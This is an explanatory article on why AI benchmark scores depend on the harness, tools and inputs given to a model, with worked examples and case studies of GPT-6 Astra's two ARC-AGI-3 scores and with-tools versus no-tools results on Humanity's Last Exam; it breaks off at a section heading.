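# Comparing AI systems fairly when their input modalities and tool access differ

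## What a score measures: the model, its tools and its inputs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers and independent testers use benchmarks to compare AI models on tasks such as answering science questions, repairing software faults, or playing games with unstated rules. Leaderboards rank models by score, and companies put their best figures in their announcements. During a test, software gives the model the tasks, may let it browse the web or run code, and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. Changing this software can greatly change the score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, scored 62.7% on the game benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with one piece of software and 99.9% with another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure.

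### Model, harness and system

A diner photographs a restaurant bill and asks an assistant app on her phone to split it between four people.

| Term | Meaning | In the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network itself, at a stated reasoning setting, without the software around it | The network that reads the bill and composes the reply |
| Harness (or scaffold) | The software that prompts a model, gives it tools, keeps its memory and turns its output into actions | The part of the app that passes on the photo, keeps earlier messages and runs any sum the model requests |
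| Tool | An outside function that a model can call | A calculator |
| System | A model together with its harness, tools and safeguards, as someone would use it | The whole app |
| Affordance | Something a system is able to do or take in during a test | Receiving a photo, or doing exact sums |
| Modality | A type of input or output | Image in, text out |
| Elicitation | The work of finding prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do | Discovering that the app makes fewer mistakes if the diner tells it to list the dishes first |
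| Safeguards | Filters, refusals or rerouting that a provider adds around a model | A filter that hides the card number on the bill |

The reasoning setting controls how much working a model writes out before it answers. It belongs in the definition of a model because the same network can fail a problem at a low setting and solve it at a high one.

Usage of "harness" and "scaffold" varies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and distinguishes both from an "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that runs the tasks and grades the results. An agent is a system that uses tools in a loop and works out for itself how to reach a goal. That is roughly the definition in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network for AI measurement whose members include the United States, the United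 Kingdom and the European Union.

In such a loop, the harness assembles a text from the task, the standing instructions, a list of tools and a record of earlier steps. The model responds with more text. The harness interprets that text as a final answer, a request for a tool or a malformed string. If the model requested a tool, the harness runs it and adds the result to the record. It also shortens the record when it grows too long and ends the run after a certain number of steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, treat every one of these steps as a choice built into the harness, and they write a score as B(M, H), which depends on both the model M and the harness H. A leaderboard that lists only the model's name therefore omits one of the two things the score depends on.

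### Three kinds of unequal access

Some models cannot process a test's inputs, as when a text-only model is given a photographed bill. Testers can leave such a model out. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which crosses models with harnesses on six benchmarks, omits DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview from two of them because the model lacks the multimodal support that the tasks require. The study's overall summaries therefore cover only the three remaining models. Testers can also send the input to another model. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on 99 professional tasks, and in one harness the images in four of those tasks went to a sister model, the provider's usual fallback. Four tasks in 99 can hardly distort the total, but on a test made mostly of images, the score would largely measure the sister model's performance.

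In other cases, the model can use a tool but the tester did not supply it. A chatbot may search the web in its own app but answer without searching when a tester uses it through a programming interface with search turned off. This gap is the easiest to close, since the tester only has to turn the tool on, but doing so may change what the test measures.

Differences are harder to spot when both models have the same tool but in different versions. Two assistants may search the web with different search engines, and two agents may both keep notes but differ in how much of them they see later. Li and colleagues found an example in the shell, the tool an agent uses to run commands on a computer. Shell commands have no default time limit in a harness called PI, while the other harnesses in the study cut them off. In 34 runs under PI, the agent's last command never returned and the run hung. A comparison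 table with a tick under "shell" for every system would hide this difference. The connection to the model can also affect scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, relays a report from the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on one test between MiniMax's own programming interface and a standard one.

Identical tools don't guarantee equal access either. *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) points out that a model may have learned to use tools under particular conventions during training. A harness can therefore suit the model well or badly before it starts reasoning about the task.

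### Two models and a calculator

Suppose a test has 100 word problems, and the solver must work out which calculation each one needs before doing it. Sixty need a short calculation and 40 need a long multiplication. Model A picks the right calculation 90% of the time but gets only a quarter of its long multiplications right. Model B picks the right calculation 80% of the time and gets three quarters of its long multiplications right. Neither makes mistakes on short calculations. Without a calculator, A solves 63 problems (54 short and 9 long) and B solves 72 (48 short and 24 long). With a calculator, which removes the multiplication errors, A solves 90 and B solves 80.

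| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 63 | 90 |
| Model B | 72 | 80 |

If only A gets the calculator, the published scores are 90 for A and 72 for B, and A goes from 9 points behind to 18 points ahead. B would also have gained 8 points with a calculator. Treating the models equally shrinks A's lead but does not settle the ranking, because B wins by 9 when neither has a calculator and A wins by 10 when both do. The calculator adds 27 points to A's score and 8 to B's. The 19-point difference between those gains is the model-harness interaction, the part of a score that arises because a harness helps some models more than others.

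Now suppose the calculator requires a notation that was not in B's training data, so half of B's requests for long multiplications fail. B solves 48 short problems and 16 long ones. Its total of 64 is lower than its score without a calculator, even though both models have the same tool.

### Three questions and the tests that answer them

Which of these figures to publish depends on what the reader wants to know. For a buyer choosing between systems, the test should use finished products as sold, with their default settings and safeguards, on tasks like the buyer's own. If one app has a calculator and its rival doesn't, the test should keep that difference, because it will affect the buyer too. The results should also include price. On a set of hard command-line tasks, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, and the cheaper arrangement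 scored higher. However, testing finished systems can't show how much of the result comes from the model.

To find out which model is stronger under equal conditions, a researcher needs a common-conditions comparison, in which every model gets the same harness, tools and limits. ARC Prize runs its Standard harness for this purpose and describes it as a "minimal, provider-neutral interface". Epoch AI also considers a standardised scaffold usually enough for comparing models. Zhang and colleagues endorse the method, which they call a locked-harness protocol, but add that the ranking holds only under the harness the tester picked. Giving every model the awkward calculator from the example would make the conditions equal, but the comparison would still be misleading.

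Another question is how much a model could do if someone equipped it well. This matters to people who plan to build on the model and to people who worry about what others might do with it. To find out, testers must try different prompts, tools and settings on that particular model, a process called elicitation. In a best-conditions comparison, they do this for several models and compare the results, with each model using the harness and tools that suit it best. ARC Prize moves in this direction with its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the context-management features its provider designed.

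In either kind of comparison, every model's answers have to be graded the same way. NAAIMES advises that scoring should always be comparable, but that how far to standardise the conditions under which models produce their answers depends on the goal. It also notes that a model's performance with a poorly suited prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a better one.

A company's own harness does not always provide the best conditions for its model. Li and colleagues paired five models with four general-purpose harnesses on three sets of tasks, and also ran Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of the three sets, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. For four of the five models, the best harness changed with the tasks, so testers have to find the best conditions by trying them.

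The same study contains a real version of the calculator example. On 63 command-line tasks from a benchmark called Terminal-Bench 4, Claude solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in the harness OpenHands. In another harness, PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT-6 Astra solved 38. Testing both models in the same harness could therefore rank either model first, depending on the harness. With each model in its better harness, GPT-6 Astra solved 38 tasks and Claude solved 36. Each model's score counts a single run of each task, so a difference of two tasks is too small to show which model is better.

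### Performance and competence

Psychologists faced unequal test conditions long before AI testers did. They distinguish performance, which is what a creature does in a test, from competence, which is its underlying knowledge or capacity. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied this distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface. Their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Adapting a test to its subject does not always reveal hidden competence, however. Because chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for speech, researchers taught sign language to one of them, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax.

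Firestone calls a comparison "species-fair" when it takes such constraints into account, and he draws his methods from research on image recognition. Experimenters have given networks human limits by passing pictures through a model of the retina before the network classifies them. They have also had people label meaningless patterns using only a network's short list of words. People then agreed with the network's strange labels more often than chance.

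Testing people and networks under identical conditions can be misleading. People recognise a small piece of a picture almost perfectly until it shrinks past a certain size, and then they fail abruptly. Networks seemed to decline gradually when tested on pieces selected for people, but they showed the same sharp drop on pieces selected for networks. The apparent difference came from how the experimenters had selected the pieces. Equalising the limits resembles a common-conditions comparison, while giving each side its own materials resembles a best-conditions one.

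The argument that equal treatment can be unfair rests on what psychologists call auxiliary task demands, which are things a test requires that aren't part of the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of a student who cannot solve a problem in her head but solves it immediately with pen and paper. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how unequally such demands can affect different models. They tested four abilities in 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each ability. For grammar, the more demanding method is to ask the model which of two sentences is more correct, and the less demanding one is to check whether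 the model assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

The more demanding methods generally produced lower scores, and smaller models tended to lose more. The link with size was statistically significant for three of the four abilities, though the Pythia family showed little sign of it. The same demand can therefore make the gap between a strong model's score and a weak one's larger than the real difference in ability. Hu and Frank also stress that a test with fewer auxiliary demands is purer, not necessarily more lenient. For example, putting sums in a story adds an auxiliary demand to an arithmetic test, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

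Those were small models by the standards of 2026, but larger ones still fail because of incidental demands. OpenHands ends a run when an agent keeps repeating the same failing action. In the study by Li and colleagues, it ended 55 runs this way, and 48 of them were runs of Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the content the command needed. On one task, Kimi had finished its design when it sent the faulty command four times, and OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in two other harnesses. The rule applied to every model in OpenHands but affected Kimi far more than the others. Counting the stopped runs as failures is unfair when judging Kimi's ability to design software, but a team about to run Kimi in OpenHands needs to know about them.

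### How far allowances should go

If testers can blame every failure on a missing tool or a poor prompt, however, no result can count against a model. A dispute over analogies, which Millière and Rathkopf recount, shows how hard it is to decide which allowances to make. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average people at puzzles with strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw the scores fall, and concluded that the models lacked any general capacity for analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, which language models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap, because people can glance back at the shuffled alphabet. A sceptic could answer that keeping one's place in an unfamiliar order is part of the skill, and that a model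 with an interpreter might write a program to search for the rule instead of recognising it.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as incidental only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability under study. Long multiplication meets both conditions if the word problems are meant to measure whether the model chooses the right calculation, so it is reasonable to allow a calculator. If the problems are meant to measure arithmetic, the calculator does the arithmetic and the score no longer measures the model.

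A failure that persists after reasonable allowances also deserves more weight than one that nobody has examined. Firestone describes image-recognition networks that learned many relations between shapes but stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. He notes that human limits could not explain the gap, since people did better. People and networks chose between the same two labels, and the images were not evidently tailored to people. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone concedes that a gentler test might still uncover the ability, but few superficial explanations remain.

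Testers can also introduce error. If they adjust a harness for one model while watching its score, they may fit the harness to those particular tasks, a risk that Epoch AI calls hill-climbing on the evaluation. NAAIMES recommends tuning on separate items. As a starting point, it suggests two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final measurement, which testers should not look at beforehand. The best-harness figures from Li and colleagues lack this protection because each model's best harness was selected using its scores on the same tasks that supply the figure. The highest of several noisy results tends to overstate performance, so the 38 and the 36 are probably both slightly too high.

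## One model with two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, tried to keep such tuning out of ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra has two scores. It released the benchmark in March 2026 as a set of 135 small puzzle games. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal, so they have to try the controls, watch what changes, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize withholds the rest so that nobody can prepare for them, and tests commercial models on 55 of those. It calls the 55 "semi-private" because the games pass through the model companies' servers during a test.

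### What people and models receive

A person playing ARC-AGI-3 sees a coloured picture and uses buttons or a keyboard, while a model receives text. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes the input as a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each with one of 16 colour codes, plus a list of the allowed actions. The model replies with the name of an action. For the one action that points at a cell, ARC Prize also requires the cell's coordinates. The games need no image input, so text-only models can play too.

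The score counts actions and ignores how long the player thinks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

level score = (human actions ÷ model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 gets 25% for the level, and a model that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Because the ratio of human actions to model actions is squared, a model can play fairly capably and still score low. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the human standard would score about 8%.

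At launch, according to The Decoder, the human standard was the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize described it as the median number of actions among the people who completed a level, which is easier to match. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People have solved every game, but the typical person does not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

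ARC Prize says in its *Official Testing Policy* that it tries to replicate "the exact same testing procedure for all test-takers", whether human or AI. It achieves this only in part. People and models play the same games with the same actions and no instructions. But a person takes in the picture at a glance, while a model reads 4,096 colour codes, in which a cell and the one below it are 64 places apart. Memory also differs. A model can write notes and reread recent screens exactly, while the human testers had no scratch pad. But unlike a person, a model under the official harness does not remember at each move what it was thinking at the previous one.

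ARC Prize turns off code execution and web search by default. A model that searched the web could leak the private games, and ARC Prize wants anyone who uses tools to turn them on deliberately and declare them. Code would also give models an aid that the human testers lacked. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code in a harness called PRO-LONG, the model wrote a program to find routes through a maze game, then others to handle combat, predict the movements of patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

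### Why the official board barred custom harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the highest score by a leading model was 0.37%, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. ARC Prize gave every model the same system prompt and allowed no custom harnesses. According to The Decoder, it wanted to measure the model's own general intelligence, not the human intelligence that goes into building a system for one task. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet argued that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a generally intelligent machine shouldn't need hand-made prompts either.

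A test with Duke University supported the rule. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Without the harness, it scored 0% on both. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the text grids well enough to play at least one game. The Decoder concluded from the harness's 0% on the unfamiliar game that custom strategies do not transfer to unseen games, but one game is weak evidence for that.

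Developers can still submit custom harnesses to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where they report their own scores on the public games. The Duke team's agent, which searches its game logs and analyses them with Python scripts, scored 50.2% there. By the end of July, three other entries had reached 99% or more. One of them, which cost only $400 to run, had the model write a program that simulates the game and then plan its moves inside that program. These scores do not refute the rule, because developers can study the public games while they build. ARC Prize entered a "Human Intelligence Harness" with as much human knowledge built in as possible, and it scored 95.3%.

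However, code and memory did not guarantee a high score. ARC Prize also adapted OpenClaw, a harness that allowed both, but it scored only 5.2%.

### OpenAI's two settings

In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model on the benchmark, scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. On July 24, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation ran the model only at the High reasoning setting because the testing window was so short. Five days later, OpenAI published its own investigation of some of Sol's attempts. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which looked for failure patterns in recorded games, had prompted OpenAI to examine them.

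OpenAI found that much of Sol's trouble came from what the official harness discarded. Sol reasons about the position in private messages before each move, and the harness deleted these messages after every action. It kept a record of past moves and the brief notes that accompanied them. ARC Prize's posts in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* show that it had earlier reworded its prompt to invite such notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. At one character per cell, a screen is 4,096 characters, so the record would hold only about 42 screens.

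Suppose a game has a locked door and several switches. At move 12 the model works out that the red switch opens the door only if the player is carrying a yellow block. It plans nine moves, makes the first one and writes the note "fetch yellow block". At move 13 it can see the earlier screens and the note, but it has lost the rule about the switch, the other eight moves and the ideas it had already ruled out. It has to work these out again, and may choose a different plan and undo its last move. The repeated thinking uses extra tokens (the units of text that companies charge for), and any wasted moves lower the score. Later the harness also drops the screens that showed how the switch works, so the model may have to experiment again.

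OpenAI changed two settings. "Retained reasoning" keeps the private messages in the conversation, and "compaction" summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. ARC Prize later built both into its Provider Adapter harness.

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Notes the model writes for itself | Kept | Kept in the conversation |
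| Private reasoning | Discarded after each action | Kept, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read |
| History that grows too long | Oldest part dropped | Summarised |

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports that the model spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had passed the first level on the official board. Part of the gain may also have come from wasting fewer moves on levels it could already finish. The formula squares efficiency, so a model that finished the same levels with about 40% fewer actions would nearly triple its score.

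OpenAI ran this test on its own model, and its figures show only the combined effect of the two settings. Still, the explanation fits what OpenAI saw in the games. A harness can also raise Sol's score much further. Zeng and colleagues report 95.35% for Sol on the same public games with their harness, which has the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against past moves. That score is somewhat inflated because they reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

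The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's score of 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. These scores do not show which model is better, because OpenAI measured Sol on the public games, while ARC Prize measured Opus 5 on the semi-private ones. It is also hard to convert one score into the other, because ARC Prize expects models to do better on the semi-private games, but Sol did worse on them under the official harness.

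The earlier comparison, 7.8% for Sol against 30.2% for Opus 5, may have been unequal too. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. Chollet replied that ARC Prize should keep its March ban on custom harnesses built for the benchmark, but could now allow general settings open to every customer, including a company's ordinary memory features. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but considered it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and costs.

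### GPT-6 Astra under both harnesses

In early September ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra at six reasoning settings under each harness, all on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning setting | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
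| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Off | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

ARC Prize compared the best result under each harness, so the 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different reasoning settings. With the reasoning setting held equal, the gap ranges from 36 points at Max to 80 points at Low. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

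With reasoning off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. This complicates OpenAI's explanation for Sol. A model with reasoning off should have little or no private reasoning to lose, yet Astra's score in that setting still differed by more than 61 points between the harnesses. Much of Astra's benefit therefore probably came from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation.

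Under the Standard harness, Astra also unexpectedly did twice as well with reasoning off as it did at the Low setting. This may be because the model does more of its working in visible notes when reasoning is off, and the harness keeps those notes, whereas at Low it does that working in hidden reasoning, which is lost. ARC Prize does not offer an explanation, and it runs each test only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

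Astra could write very good notes. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for each game, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. But at the Max setting, its notes did not make up for the lack of the adapter. With the adapter, Astra at Max used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

The models may also have been tested with unequal budgets. ARC Prize's policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all 12 of Astra's runs cost more. When Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit while scoring 1.5%, ARC Prize announced it would impose a hard maximum cost per game. ARC Prize does not explain the exception for Astra in its policy or in its report on the model. If the limit ended some earlier models' games, the gap between their scores and Astra's reflects differences in budget as well as ability.

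### The comparison that circulated

Many readers saw Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison without mentioning the harnesses.

With both models in the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, a lead of about 55 points for Astra. The change of harness added another 37. ARC Prize's *Results* lists no Provider Adapter score for Sol, so Astra's lead in that harness can't be calculated. OpenAI's experiment suggests that the adapter would have raised Sol's score considerably, but it used the public games.

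TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The same trained network played in both harnesses, and the Provider Adapter contained no solutions to the games. As TNW itself says, the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. The 99.9% score is a real result for Astra with its usual memory features.

The published figures also varied slightly. According to TNW, OpenAI gave journalists a draft with a score of 98.6%, which matches Astra's result at Max, then put 99.99% in the live announcement. ARC Prize reported 99.9% and now lists 99.95%. Chollet once gave the Standard score as 66%, but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%. TNW also cites Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures after the announcement went live, though the ones TNW describes are from other benchmarks. None of these differences changes the comparison between the harnesses.

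### The case for each harness

ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness treats every company alike and provides all the information a player needs to solve each game. The model only has to decide what to write down, which ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should be able to do.

OpenAI objects that its models do not normally work this way. It trains them to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and it runs them like that in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. That training gives a model little incentive to write down everything it will need for the next move. The Standard harness turns off the memory the model relies on, so the score partly measures how well the model plays without it. OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that favour its models, but the comparison with people supports its point, because human testers did not forget their plans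 after every move.

Whether note-taking belongs in the test depends on what ARC-AGI-3 should measure. ARC Prize names four abilities: exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out the plan. Saving one's thoughts before they are lost is not among them. Having to do so also lowers scores, so it looks like the kind of incidental demand that Millière and Rathkopf would remove. A defender of the Standard harness could answer that choosing which facts matter is part of building a model of the game. That is plausible for the game's rules, but less so for a plan the AI made one move ago.

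The Provider Adapter also has a weakness for comparing companies, because each company designs its own features for managing long conversations. A high score may partly reflect a good method of summarising, and a company without such features would be at a disadvantage even if its model were just as good at the games. ARC Prize cannot read OpenAI's reasoning state or give it to Claude or Gemini. Since both harnesses have weaknesses, ARC Prize's decision to report and label both scores is better than choosing one.

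### The ranking in December 2026

ARC Prize has since tested models from Anthropic and Google, and newer ones from OpenAI, under both conditions. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Standard scores in the table below. It also reports the Provider Adapter scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which match ARC Prize's own list. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from that list, which does not name the harness. It is almost certainly the adapter score, since Faisal gives 81.2% for the same model in the Standard harness.

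| Model | Company | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

Claude leads by 11 points in the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads in the Provider Adapter, where less than 3 points separate all three models. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by about that much between reasoning settings, so the order there means little. The games have become too easy for their scores to rank the leading models when those models keep their memory.

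The models' scores still differ under the Standard harness, but part of the difference reflects how much each model loses without its usual memory. Gemini loses almost three times as many points as Claude, an example of model-harness interaction. Claude may be better at writing notes for itself, or it may depend less on its earlier reasoning. The scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

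ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that its results come from either harness, but the foundation's main results table has a single ARC-AGI-3 column with one figure per model and no harness labels. The column includes both the 7.78% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in July with the official harness of the time and the 100% that GPT-6.2 Astra scored with the Provider Adapter. Subtracting one score from the other repeats the mistake that TNW corrected in September. The column also gives 72.44% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 10.05% for xAI's Grok 4.7, but the table does not show whether those two models played under the same conditions.

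## Humanity's Last Exam with and without search and code

ARC Prize turns off search and code by default, but many developers publish Humanity's Last Exam scores both with and without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts. Examples include counting the paired tendons supported by a small bone in a hummingbird and identifying the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew. About 14% of the questions need an image as well as text.

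The exam is closed-ended, meaning each question has one short answer that a grader can check. It can be given closed-book, where the model must rely on what it learned in training and its own reasoning, or open-book, where it can also look things up and often run code.

The organisers tried each question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. After more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions remained, and expert reviewers chose the final set from these. The best score Phan and colleagues recorded at the time was 13.4%, from OpenAI's o3-mini. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported scores of 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them.

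### What search and code change

Search helps most when a question depends on an obscure fact. Without search, a model can answer the hummingbird question only if it learned the anatomy in training or can infer it. With search, it can look for a description of the bone, but must choose good search terms, recognise a reliable page and read it correctly. Phan and colleagues asked contributors for questions that a simple look-up could not answer, but an agent can make dozens of searches and combine the results, so it may solve questions that no single page answers.

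Code helps with other questions. One computer science question is about which kinds of graph (networks of points and lines) lead a given random process to settle into a uniform distribution. A closed-book model has to reason its way to the answer, while a model with code can also simulate the process on small graphs to rule out some options.

On tests full of calculations, access to tools can affect scores more than anything else in the set-up. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduces the materials science benchmark MatSciBench and finds that removing tools cuts the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 74% to 38%. Changing the prompt moved scores by only 5 to 9 points on the benchmarks it reproduces. The paper explains that engineering questions often depend on computation that needs tools. Without them, o4-mini may often have identified the right calculation but failed to carry it out,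 like Model A in the calculator example. The paper recommends that benchmark authors report a range of scores across reasonable set-ups instead of a single figure.

Tools can also have a small effect. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 research-level mathematics problems, four times each. The model scored 91.3% without tools and 93.9% with them, a difference of 5 successes in 196 attempts. A stronger model may need less help with calculation, and these problems may also require less calculation.

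On Humanity's Last Exam, developers usually turn on search and code together. Fable 5.1 scored 4.1 points higher with both than with neither, but we can't tell from those two scores how much each tool contributed.

### Comparing like with like

The table gives scores on the full exam for models with a published figure in each condition.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 points |
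| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% | 54.7% | 7.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 51.4% | 7.0 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 42.8% | 50.4% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 points |

The figures for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5 come from Anthropic's September system card. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Both scores for Mythos Preview come from a web page, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, that summarizes an earlier Anthropic system card.

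For the other four models, the with-tools scores come from Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which collects developers' own figures. Zoom, the video-meeting company, also has its own system on the board. The lower scores come from There's AI For That's aggregator page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, which does not indicate whether the models had tools. They almost certainly did not, because the same models score 7 to 11 points higher on Zoom's board.

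Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools but by only 1.4 with them. The gap may narrow because search supplies facts that Opus 5 lacks, or because the remaining questions are too hard for both models even with search. Comparing Opus 5's 63.6% with tools to Fable 5.1's 60.9% without them would rank the models in the wrong order, since Fable 5.1 leads both when the two models have tools and when neither does.

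The website There's An AI For That makes this kind of mistake. It ranks Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, first with 54.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 46.9%, but Kimi's score is with tools and Opus 4.7's is without. With tools, Opus 4.7 scores 54.7%, and the 0.7-point difference is too small to rank the two models.

Tools can also change the ranking. GPT-5.5 trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3 points without tools and leads by 0.8 points with them. GPT-5.5 may be better at using tools, but each company chose its own tools, so OpenAI may have supplied better ones.

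OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra lists only a with-tools score for the model, 57.2%, and does not specify the tools. Fable 5.1's score in the same table is 65.0%, which is 7.8 points higher. Better tools are unlikely to explain the whole lead, because Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools. Differences in grading or exam questions in Fable 5.1's training data may also explain some of it.

The amount of text a model can process also varies. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 web search, page fetching and code execution, with a limit of 1 million tokens per question and no summarising of earlier work. Mythos Preview had the same kinds of tools but could use up to 3 million tokens, with its earlier work summarised every 50,000. Fable 5.1 leads Mythos Preview by 4.1 points without tools and by 0.3 with them. The higher limit may have helped Mythos Preview narrow the gap, though the two runs may also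 have differed in which websites they blocked.

Some products use more computation on each question, often by running several attempts in parallel and combining them. On Zoom's board, this kind of mode adds about as much as tools do. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 57.2% against 52.2% for GPT-5.5, Muse Spark's Contemplating mode scores 58.4% against 50.4%, and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy scores 44.4% against 38.6% for Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra's 57.2% is 5 points better than GPT-5.5 but no better than GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic normally averages five separate trials, which makes a score more reliable without raising it.

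Safeguards can lower a score too. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in one test and scored 53%. If the refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got about 58% of the other questions right, which is close to its no-tools score in Anthropic's test.

### The text-only subset

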